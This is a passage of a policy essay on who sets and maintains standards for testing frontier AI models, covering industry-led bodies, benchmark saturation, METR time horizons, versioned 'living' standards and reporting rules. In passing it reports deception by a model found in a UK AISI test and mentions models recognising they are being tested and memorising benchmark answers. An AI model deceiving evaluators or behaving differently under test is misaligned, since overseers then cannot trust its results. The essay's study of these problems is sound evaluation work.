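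The reported candidates for its leadership included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, a former science adviser to President Biden; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises NIST's centre. 李 reports that the working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Several of these people have no obvious tie to the founding companies. The two possible scientific advisers show how hard it would be to avoid overlapping roles, since METR might need accreditation from a body that its founder advised.

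Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, though the rules could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, as judged by benchmarks the Authority would write. Leaving these developers out spares them the cost of assessment for now, which counts against the theory that the founders simply want to burden their rivals. But the founders could still write rules that suit their own business models. For example, they could require developers to monitor users and suspend suspicious accounts, which a company can do if it runs its model on its own servers but not if it lets anyone download it. Such a rule might be justified, because nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the developers with the strongest reason to argue against it would have had no say when the Authority adopted it.

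The comparison with FINRA makes the Authority sound more accountable than it would be under the reported plan. American law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Governors from outside the industry outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Stan notes that the three companies have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. If membership were voluntary, a developer facing an unwelcome decision could leave.

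By late November, the companies' public proposals still did not say who would hold those powers. OpenAI wants each developer to show that people can monitor its model well enough before the model passes the first threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company specified neither the threshold nor the evidence needed to pass, and that an agreement should name who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a "fancy" way of saying "there are no limits". That seems too harsh for a document that OpenAI presents as a starting point, but nobody has yet set a limit that developers would have to follow.

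### The Joint Commitment

On September 29, a few days after the plan for the Authority became public, Trump met technology executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continuing the US policy of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the White House's terms as "police yourselves".

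Meta and Nvidia signed this accord although their chief executives had opposed the earlier plan for a regulatory body. They may have found the accord easier to accept because it is voluntary and lets each company run its own controls. The Authority would have fewer members but could impose more detailed requirements on them.

The two arrangements could also become connected. All six signatories promised independent audits, and someone has to decide which auditors are qualified and independent. If the Authority does this instead of the government, three of the signatories will in effect decide which auditors the other three can use to keep their promise.

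### Playbooks, specifications and draft laws

Companies can influence standards without founding a regulator. In May 2026, OpenAI published a playbook for third-party evaluations, in which it asks evaluators to disclose which system they tested, its tools and scaffold, their elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks they made on the results. These are largely the facts readers need to compare assessments. But OpenAI's summary of the playbook doesn't mention disclosing who chose the evaluator, who paid, or whether the developer could block publication, which someone from outside the industry might have put first.

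OpenAI also helped found the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. Appia will turn international standards and existing frameworks into specific criteria that an assessor can check, to help organisations in different countries trust one another's results. This leaves room for influence because Appia will have to interpret the standards. If a standard requires "adequate elicitation", for example, Appia would have to decide whether that means one week's work or four. Its specifications will be open, so critics can see such choices, but they will need time and money to contest them.

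Companies can also shape the law itself by drafting bills. On October 16, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), Anthropic responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that wording.

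Companies often draft bills, and legislators are free to reject them. The leak still shows the advantage of writing the first draft, because Anthropic could discuss its text with congressional offices before its critics had seen it. The quick promise of a revision suggests that publication reduces this advantage.

The leading companies don't all want the same rules, and they don't always want weak ones. Lehane endorsed two California bills on outside assessment. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements for auditors. He also called for mandatory national requirements and wrote that industry standards should "complement—not replace" them. But he wanted the national rules to cover only a "handful of well-resourced laboratories". This would spare small companies the costs discussed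 earlier, but it would also make those laboratories the obvious ones to consult.

### How many seats companies hold

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the 143 members of the European committee writing technical standards for the EU's AI Act. Its report *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each, Google at least three and Amazon two, so these four companies together had about as many members as all of civil society.

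The number of corporate members is weak evidence of who would control a dangerous capability test. The committee's standards mainly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and most of the corporate members didn't work for a developer of frontier models. National standards bodies, rather than individual members, cast the formal votes. The count also gives a silent member the same weight as an editor who rewrites every draft. Researchers could measure influence better by recording who proposed each change and whether the committee accepted it.

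The EU's Code of Practice is more relevant because it covers how developers assess the most capable models. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting it, but the chairs also held separate workshops with the companies that would have to follow it. There are good reasons to ask those companies whether a requirement is workable, but a count of participants would show a small industry share and leave out this extra access.

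### Whether only the companies can do it

Supporters of an industry body argue that developers understand their models far better than anyone else and that the government had stopped making progress. The first point is strong for some parts of an assessment, because developers know which scaffolds work, how a model was trained and which safeguards an outside tester has to switch off. This is a reason to make them share information and comment on drafts, but not to let them decide how much risk the public accepts or what happens to a company whose model fails.

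Outsiders also notice things that developers miss. In the 2026 cyber incidents, UK AISI's test revealed deception by Mythos 5 that Anthropic had not reported from its own cases. A committee of only developers would have lacked that evidence.

The second point is partly right. The planned public-private body did stall, and the three companies had wanted federal oversight, so it would be unfair to accuse them of setting out to avoid it. But other government work went ahead, including NIST's guidance and the NSA's classified benchmark. An industry body could sensibly fill gaps in incident reporting or auditor qualifications, but the case for it is weaker where public institutions already test the same abilities.

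Competition also gives companies a reason to coordinate, apart from their expertise. A company that delays a model alone may lose customers to a less careful competitor, and a shared rule reduces this disadvantage for every company. OpenAI says it faced such a disadvantage when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. But an agreement of this kind could also shield careful companies from competitors with better or cheaper products.

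Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere competes with them, and Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework their lowest score, so Gomez may dislike strict standards as well as unfair ones. His question about "who gets to participate" is still a good one. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly criticizes Anthropic, noting that the company asking the industry to slow down is also ahead of its competitors. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to respond to public concern, without solving the problem.

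### Money, votes and government approval

Compulsory funding would make a standards body less dependent on any one company's goodwill. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors. Listed companies must fund it through a levy, so none can withdraw its money after a bad inspection. A similar levy of 1% on training costs would raise $50 million from a developer that spent $5 billion. The levy would provide the substantial industry money Hassabis demands without letting donors attach conditions, but a voluntary body could not impose it.

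An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays the inspector can have a large effect. Factories in Gujarat used to hire their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed by itself. Rechecking a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability is also harder than repeating a pollution reading. Still, factories hiring their own auditors closely resembles a developer choosing its own evaluator.

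Limits on voting need to cover the power to block as well as the power to approve. If a standards board has 12 votes and needs eight to adopt a rule, founding companies with five votes can block any change, because the other members have only seven. Capping the founding companies at four votes would prevent this. FINRA reserves some board seats for small firms, which prevents the largest firms from speaking for the whole industry. The Authority could similarly reserve seats for open-model developers and for people who study AI harms. It would also need rules on recent employment and funding, since a former employee of a founding company might fill an "independent" seat.

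Public comment is inexpensive and would have exposed Anthropic's draft bill to criticism earlier, but it doesn't give everyone equal influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules and found that agencies appeared to change their rules to suit business commenters but not other interests. Businesses may have sent better evidence or been harder to ignore. A standards body could reduce the difference by paying some outside reviewers to examine drafts and by explaining in writing why it rejected each substantial objection.

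Requiring a government agency to approve the rules would fill the Authority's clearest gap compared with FINRA. The agency could reject a rule that excluded competitors without a safety reason, and developers and members of the public could appeal to it. But an agency that relied on the same few experts might approve whatever they had drafted, and a White House that prefers self-regulation might not review the rules closely. The agency would therefore need its own technical staff, which critics say NIST's centre also lacks.

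Accreditation could exclude unqualified evaluators. They are a real concern because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* But if the Authority accredits evaluators itself, the companies under test will help decide who may test them. They could exclude a strict evaluator without mentioning strictness, for example by requiring previous experience with unreleased models, which only developers can provide. A public body could instead set the qualifications and assign accredited evaluators to developers at random. It would also have to give new evaluators a way to gain experience with unreleased models, or the first few firms accredited could keep the work to themselves.

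## How standards fall behind the science, and how they can be revised quickly

Even a committee that no company dominates can only write a standard for the models and tests it knows. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to move a standard from proposal to publication, and then reviews it at least every five years. AI tests become outdated faster than this. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and that some recent ones lasted only months.

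### How long standards take

European standards take six years on average to develop, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026, the European Commission proposed cutting this to four years. The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let companies use interim outputs to help show that they comply with the law. It would also clarify when "common specifications" can stand in for a standard that isn't ready.

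The European Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, to be delivered by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months. European Parliament Research, in *AI Act* (2025), expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, seven years after the Commission proposed it. These standards mostly cover other uses of AI, so their delay is only indirect evidence of how long a standard for dangerous capability tests would take.

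A new standard can also be out of date when it appears. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, notes that existing AI risk management standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task. Two of those standards came out in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but committees had largely developed them before general-purpose models became important.

Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months and update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. The AI Act sets no interval for revising the Code itself and only directs the EU's AI Office to encourage revisions "as appropriate". The lack of a fixed interval matters less because the Code names no specific tests, so no clause becomes useless when models reach top scores on a particular test.

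### How quickly tests wear out

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the test of software tasks described earlier, in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned.

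If nobody could fairly solve those 82 problems, the highest fair score on the test would be about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, so the test could measure little further progress. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible.

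OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to correct an earlier test, and three experts reviewed every problem before publication. A standard that required it in 2024 would have looked well founded, yet the test would have needed replacing halfway through a three-year revision cycle.

Developers have had similar trouble with hazard tests. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because, unlike with earlier models, it could not clearly rule out the need for them. By February 2026, its tests of automated research were saturated too.

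A hazard test is saturated once all the leading models score high on it. It can still clear a weak model, but it can't show whether a new leading model has only the tested ability or something much more dangerous. The new model's developer then needs a harder test or has to add safeguards without one.

METR's measurements of AI "time horizons" show that even a revised test may help only briefly. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its test, which increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, this reduced the upper limit of the margin of error from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

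METR added the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, three weeks later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was 5.5 times the central estimate, so the measurement of the best model was less precise than before the revision. On May 8, 99 days after releasing version 1.1, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

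Testers can estimate how long a test will remain useful. If the test can measure horizons up to L and the best model's horizon is H, the horizon can double log₂(L/H) times before it reaches the test's limit. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, so a test that worked up to 16 hours left room for about 1.6 doublings. At METR's two recent estimates of the doubling time, 131 days and 89 days, the test would last 208 or 141 days from the release of Opus 4.5. METR posted its notice about 165 days after the release.

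### How far models can move during one revision cycle

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. METR originally estimated that it doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated the measurements with new and longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the updated doubling time was about 3.6 months.

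| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 1,024-fold |

Faisal reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If the length of these tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person about 20 years in three years' time. If it doubled every seven months instead, they would reach tasks that take about eight months.

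These figures are projections, and small errors in the doubling time change them substantially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a 10% error in a 3.6-month doubling time would change the three-year growth from 1,024-fold to about 550-fold or 2,200-fold, depending on the direction of the error.

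A thousandfold increase in task length also doesn't mean models become a thousand times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller step in capability than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

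The more serious objection is that METR's tasks are easier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal adds that models designed AI evaluations for METR, but none was good enough for its researchers to use.

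If the gap stayed at 41-fold and both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach each level in real work about 19 months after reaching it on the test. Their horizon in real work would still grow a thousandfold in three years. But Naam also found that between June and October, the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the table exaggerates progress on ordinary work. It may be more accurate for parts of a cyberattack, because an attacker can quickly check whether an exploit works, just as METR's software checks whether a model has finished a task.

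Even the slowest rate in the table is too fast for a test that stays fixed for three years. To still measure the best models at the end of that period, the test would need tasks 35 times as long as those the best models can do today, or about 35 weeks of human work. METR had measured human completion times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, because such measurements are expensive. Nobody is likely to pay many experts to each spend 35 weeks on the same task.

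### What goes wrong when a method is fixed too early

A fixed test can end up measuring the wrong thing. OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity in shared limits on AI, discussed in the previous section, shows how this might happen. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which developers measure after the first stage of a model's training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit.

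Loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one had received much more of this training and was far better at breaking into networks. A developer could comply with a law that limited only loss and still keep making its models more capable in the second stage. The other tests in OpenAI's proposal would reduce this problem if someone kept them up to date.

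A fixed test can also take time away from better ones. METR says that evaluating a model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, and that it doesn't have the capacity to measure every notable model. Suppose a team has 20 working days before a release and a compulsory test takes eight of them. If the test is saturated, the team spends 40% of its time learning almost nothing.

Readers who know a test is bad can ignore its scores, but testers still lose the time they spend running it. Maintaining an old test also takes work. OpenAI's audit of 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified needed at least 828 separate expert reviews, and its main result was a recommendation to stop using the test. If a law had still required the test, someone would have had to keep repairing it.

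### Whether waiting keeps the options open

Supporters of early standards reply that without them, testers will still settle into habits, which nobody will be required to review. No standards body adopted SWE-bench Verified, yet it became a standard metric in announcements of new models. The internet settings behind UK AISI's 2026 cyber incident were common practice too.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares companies' safety frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks change quickly and address the particular risks of advanced AI, but they often don't explicitly define risk or give reasons for a threshold. The standards have a mature vocabulary and require organisations to justify such choices, but they are often abstract and change too slowly for AI. If a company never states why it chose a threshold, outsiders will find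 it hard to argue that the reason no longer holds.

One advantage of informal habits is that people can drop them quickly. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified by publishing an article, whereas a legal requirement might have taken years to amend. The reply is therefore a good argument for requiring regular reviews of testing methods, but a weaker one for fixing a particular test in law.

### How a living standard works

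A living standard is one that people can revise often, by a set procedure, without starting again. It keeps the goals stable and puts the details in a technical annex that its maintainers can replace. For example, the main text could require developers to determine whether a model can break into a defended company network without human help. The annex would specify the current cyber range, the number of attempts, the token budget and the reference scaffold.

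Some technical guidance is already published separately. Ziosi and colleagues cite documents from the Frontier Model Forum and UK AISI as easily updatable, though neither organisation can make developers follow them. A legislature could give a technical annex legal force, but it would have to limit what the maintainers can change. For example, if the law requires safeguards for any model that scores 50% on the annex's test, switching to a harder test would let more capable models avoid the safeguards. The maintainers would have raised the acceptable level of risk without changing the main text.

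Every result under a living standard should carry a version number, because scores from different versions may not be comparable. METR labels its two versions 1.0 and 1.1 and keeps a dated list of changes, including a March 2026 correction to its statistical method. Readers need to know whether a score changed because of new tasks or a corrected calculation, since a correction can change old results without anyone rerunning a model.

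An expiry date forces maintainers to decide whether a test still works. A test of rapidly improving abilities could expire after six months, and a list of definitions after two years. In the meantime, maintainers can warn readers about problems. Epoch AI, for example, labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it also describes its own scores on 484 of the 500 tasks.

The standard must also specify what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. If the requirement lapsed, developers would benefit from delaying the replacement. If developers had to treat every model as dangerous, they would have a reason to help finish the new test, but the maintainers could block releases by doing nothing. A workable compromise would be to let an outside evaluator judge each model by other evidence for a few months. If the replacement were still not ready after that,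 developers would have to apply the stronger safeguards.

Some events should start a revision before the expiry date. Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit, observable triggers. For a test with a maximum difficulty, the trigger should depend on how long a replacement takes to build. If that takes four months and the task length models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, work has to start when the best model's horizon reaches about 46% of the maximum. For METR's 16-hour limit, that would have been a horizon of 7.4 hours.

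METR's data also show why this could still be too late. Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours, below the trigger, and Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, well above it. Maintainers had no warning from a model in between. They could avoid this problem by always working on a harder version. Sarma and colleagues similarly favour continuous development, including tests with new questions every month and programs that generate new tasks during the test.

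An incident should trigger a revision too. After Anthropic found the open internet connection in Irregular's test environment, the maintainers of a living standard could within days have required every tester to check for the same fault. They would have had little time to consult anyone, so a rule made this quickly should expire after perhaps 90 days unless the maintainers confirm it through the usual procedure.

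Publishing early drafts can also save time. In March 2025, NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", preliminary versions of standards that it revises after public comment and then passes to a standards body. In July it published an outline for a zero draft on testing AI systems. Testers can try out a draft years before the formal standard appears, and the standards body doesn't have to start from nothing. But the body still has to get its members to agree, which may take up most of the time needed to produce a standard.

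A zero draft also lets a public agency choose the starting point, an advantage companies often have now. The EU's proposal would go further by letting companies use interim outputs to help show compliance. Rules would come into use sooner, but companies would rely on texts that fewer people had checked and that might still change.

### Who may revise a standard, and how others can check them

Quick revisions give people more chances to change a standard to suit themselves, and give outsiders less time to notice. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record score. A sceptic could have suspected OpenAI of abandoning a test that it was losing. OpenAI's best defence was its evidence, which included detailed examples of flawed problems and of answers that its own model and two competitors' models had memorised.

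A public body with its own technical staff could maintain the annex, and developers, evaluators and academics could propose changes. The body would publish who proposed each change, why it accepted or rejected the change, and how several older models scored on both the old and new versions. Outsiders could then see, before the new version took effect, whether a change mostly helped one company's models.

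The procedure can be stricter for changes that relax a requirement. A harder test could take effect after 30 days, for instance, while an easier one would need 90 days of public comment and approval by people outside the body. A test that wrongly flagged harmless models would then take longer to fix, but developers could appeal in the meantime. Developers would also need to know which version applied to them, and the simplest rule is to use the version in force when testing starts.

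The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) shows that outsiders are already concerned about the slower process. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the organisations that write the EU's AI standards. If those organisations revised a standard every few months, critics without permanent staff would struggle to keep up. A fixed calendar with at most two ordinary revisions a year would make the changes easier to follow.

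### How to compare scores from different versions

The main drawback of frequent revision is that it makes progress harder to track. When METR moved to version 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The apparent improvement between the two models therefore rose from 16-fold to 59-fold, although neither had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

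METR had also switched to new software for running the tests, so it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. This showed that the software explained only a small part of the changes, and METR attributed most of the rest to the new mix of tasks and to chance. Maintainers who change two things at once need this kind of comparison to separate the effects.

METR calculated its long-run trend by combining new estimates for recent models with old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which it had not retested. This "stitched" trend had the same doubling time as before, 196 days. But stitching assumes that the two versions of the test would give those early models similar horizons, and the GPT-4 results make that uncertain.

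Testers can avoid this assumption through test linking, which examination boards use to compare exams from different years. Testers include some of the same tasks, called anchors, in both versions of the test. A common statistical model then gives each AI model an ability a and each task a difficulty b. The AI model's chance of succeeding at a task is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), which is 50% when a equals b.

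The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, so each version of a test starts with its own. Suppose that testers estimate the difficulty of three anchors separately in each version:

| Anchor task | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The tasks are the same, so the testers add 1.5 to every result on the new scale. If an old model had an ability of 1.0 on the old version and a new model has 0.5 on the new one, the new model looks weaker, but after linking, its ability is 2.0. On task B, the old model would succeed 50% of the time and the new model 73%.

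Linking also keeps a threshold at the same level when the scale changes. If a regulator required safeguards above 1.4 on the old scale, the equivalent threshold on the new scale would be −0.1, and the new model would need safeguards. If the regulator mistakenly kept the threshold at 1.4, the model would be exempt.

This works only if the anchors are as difficult as before. Suppose task C has leaked into the training data and its difficulty on the new scale falls to −1.5. Its difference becomes 3.5, and the average of the three rises to about 2.2. The testers would estimate the new model's ability at about 2.7 instead of 2.0. They could spot the leak because C's difference no longer matches those of A and B, and leave C out. But if all three anchors had leaked to the same extent, the differences would still match and the testers would not notice the leak.

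Anchors are especially likely to leak because testers have to reuse them but can replace other tasks each time. Testers should keep the anchors secret, use more than they need, and replace a few with every version.

Anchors also stop working when they saturate. If a new model always solves A, B and C, testers can tell that the anchors are easy for it but not how easy, so they can't calculate the difference between the scales. They need anchors that the old models sometimes solve and the new ones sometimes fail. When progress is fast, there may be no task that suits both the first and latest versions of the test, so testers have to link each version to the next. If each link has a standard error of 0.2 and the errors are independent, the total standard error after 12 quarterly revisions is about 0.7, which is most of the gap between the two models in the example.

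The hardest case is an ability that changes in kind. Some difficult tasks, but not others, may become easy for a model that learns to search the web. The anchors then give conflicting results even if none has leaked, and no single number can convert one scale into the other. The same could happen if testers expanded a programming test to include tasks that require judgement, such as choosing a promising line of research. They would do better to report the new tasks as a separate series.

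Human completion times do not reliably provide a common scale without anchors, even though every version of METR's test gives its results in minutes or hours. Fithian's analysis shows that equal ratios of human time are not equal steps for AI, and METR has found that new tasks can change the results. Errors in the human times add to the problem. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

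If linking fails, testers can still retest any older models they can access. METR retested only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. A living standard could require developers to keep old models available to evaluators for several years after withdrawing them from the public.

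## Standardizing procedures and reports instead of tests

Rules about how to test usually outlast the tests. OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, but any replacement will still need a margin of error, a record of the settings and a grader that accepts correct answers. Several public bodies therefore set out how testers should plan, run, document and review an assessment, but let each tester choose the tasks.

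Six developers could follow the same procedure, each using its own test, and keep most of the variety that a common test would remove. Readers would know how each developer got its result, but they still couldn't rank the six models.

### Rules for planning and running a test

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, which covers tests that software or an AI model grades. NIST released the first public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The institutes' network still linked to that draft when it published its own guidance in July. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. They include giving measures of uncertainty and not generalising beyond the evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

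Even a request for a margin of error can be ambiguous. Suppose a model always answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. It will score 60% every time, so a tester could report no uncertainty. But if the 100 questions are a sample of everything a tester might ask about the subject, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A companion report, NIST AI 800-3, analysed the results of 22 AI models on three tests and found that a more detailed statistical model often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

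Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that its draft should give more weight to reliability. An average score alone doesn't indicate how much a model would gain from repeated attempts, as the earlier example showed.

The July guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The guidance covers elicitation in more detail, recommending that evaluators first explore how the model behaves on two to five questions, then use 70–80% of the test to improve their prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

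This division prevents testers from fitting their prompts to the questions that count, but it makes the final score less precise. If a model scores 60% on 200 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, and it rises to about 14 points if only 50 of them count. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions usually matters more. A tester with a small test may therefore have to write more questions before following the advice.

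The network also wants evaluators to keep full logs of what the model and any AI grader did, check the grader against human judgements, and read the transcripts of failed runs. If a model's output mentions that it is in a test, the evaluator should report this next to the score. An outsider could use these records to look for weak elicitation that a headline score doesn't show.

The network suggests that outside evaluators compare their early results with the developer's published scores, because a large difference may mean that they are using a faulty copy of the model. This could make evaluators less independent, since one who investigates only disagreements will tend to reproduce the developer's mistakes. Checking a few results that agree would reduce this problem.

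The EU's Code of Practice carries more legal weight than these documents. Its Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is correct under the test's conditions. SWE-bench Verified lacked this on many problems because its automatic checks rejected correct solutions. A result has external validity if it also holds outside the test, which is doubtful for METR's time horizons if real work is much harder than METR's tasks. A result is reproducible if someone else can repeat the work and get about the same answer. Outsiders can't repeat METR's investigation at Anthropic because the company redacted much of the evidence.

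These requirements can conflict. Anyone can repeat a multiple-choice test exactly, but it reveals little about what an attacker could do in a laboratory. An eight-week trial with novices is closer to the real threat but much harder to repeat. Two developers could therefore use very different evidence to try to satisfy Appendix 3.

### What the institutes' guidance leaves out

The network's document covers only existing automated tests. It gives no guidance on building tests or interpreting their results. It also excludes tests of AI agents, red-teaming (attempts to break through a model's safeguards), assessments that need expert judgement, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people.

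Much of the best evidence about dangerous abilities comes from kinds of test that the document excludes. UK AISI's Zero Energy range tests an agent, and the biology trial with 153 participants measured how much AI helped people. The document covers multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, and the network says many of its practices also suit agents. But knowledge tests usually give only a first sign of danger.

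The network warns that automated grading pushes testers towards measuring abilities that a machine can score easily. Guidance that covers only automated tests could add to this pressure, because testers can show that an automated test followed recognised practice but have less guidance to cite in support of an unusual study with human participants.

The lack of guidance on interpretation is serious, since organisations can agree on the results of a test and disagree about what they mean. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, suggest asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected science test that people often use to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. A procedural standard could require every report to answer these questions, whatever test it describes.

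Some of the gaps may soon close. NIST's AI 800-2 draft already addresses agents, and UK AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft about studies of human performance.

### A vague sentence rewritten to meet STREAM

Even a well-run test is of little use to outsiders if the report doesn't explain how the testers ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 questions, but a report on one test usually needs to answer only 22 or 23, because some apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders. The questions cover the quality of the report, not of the test itself.

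Suppose a company writes that "Model Q performed below expert level on our internal virology test and does not provide meaningful help to malicious actors." The table shows what the company might add to meet STREAM.

| Subject | What the company adds | What a reader can now check |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The test concerns a novice whose laboratory work keeps failing. A score clearly below the experts' average rules out concern. A government institute has seen a sample question and confirms that it fits this threat. | Whether the test suits the threat, and what result would have worried the company |
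| Questions and grading | Eight virologists wrote 200 short-answer questions, and two others checked each one. An AI grader agreed with human experts on 93% of a sample of answers. | Whether grading errors could explain the result |
| Elicitation | The company tested the release version with safeguards off, one attempt per question and no web search. It spent two days improving the prompt on separate questions. | Whether an attacker could get more from the model |
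| Model's score | Model Q averaged 30% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 24–36%. With web search, it averaged 41%. | How much the score depends on the set-up |
| Comparison | Twelve virologists answered questions in their own field, with web search and 30 minutes per question. They averaged 38%. | Whether "expert level" is a fair comparison |
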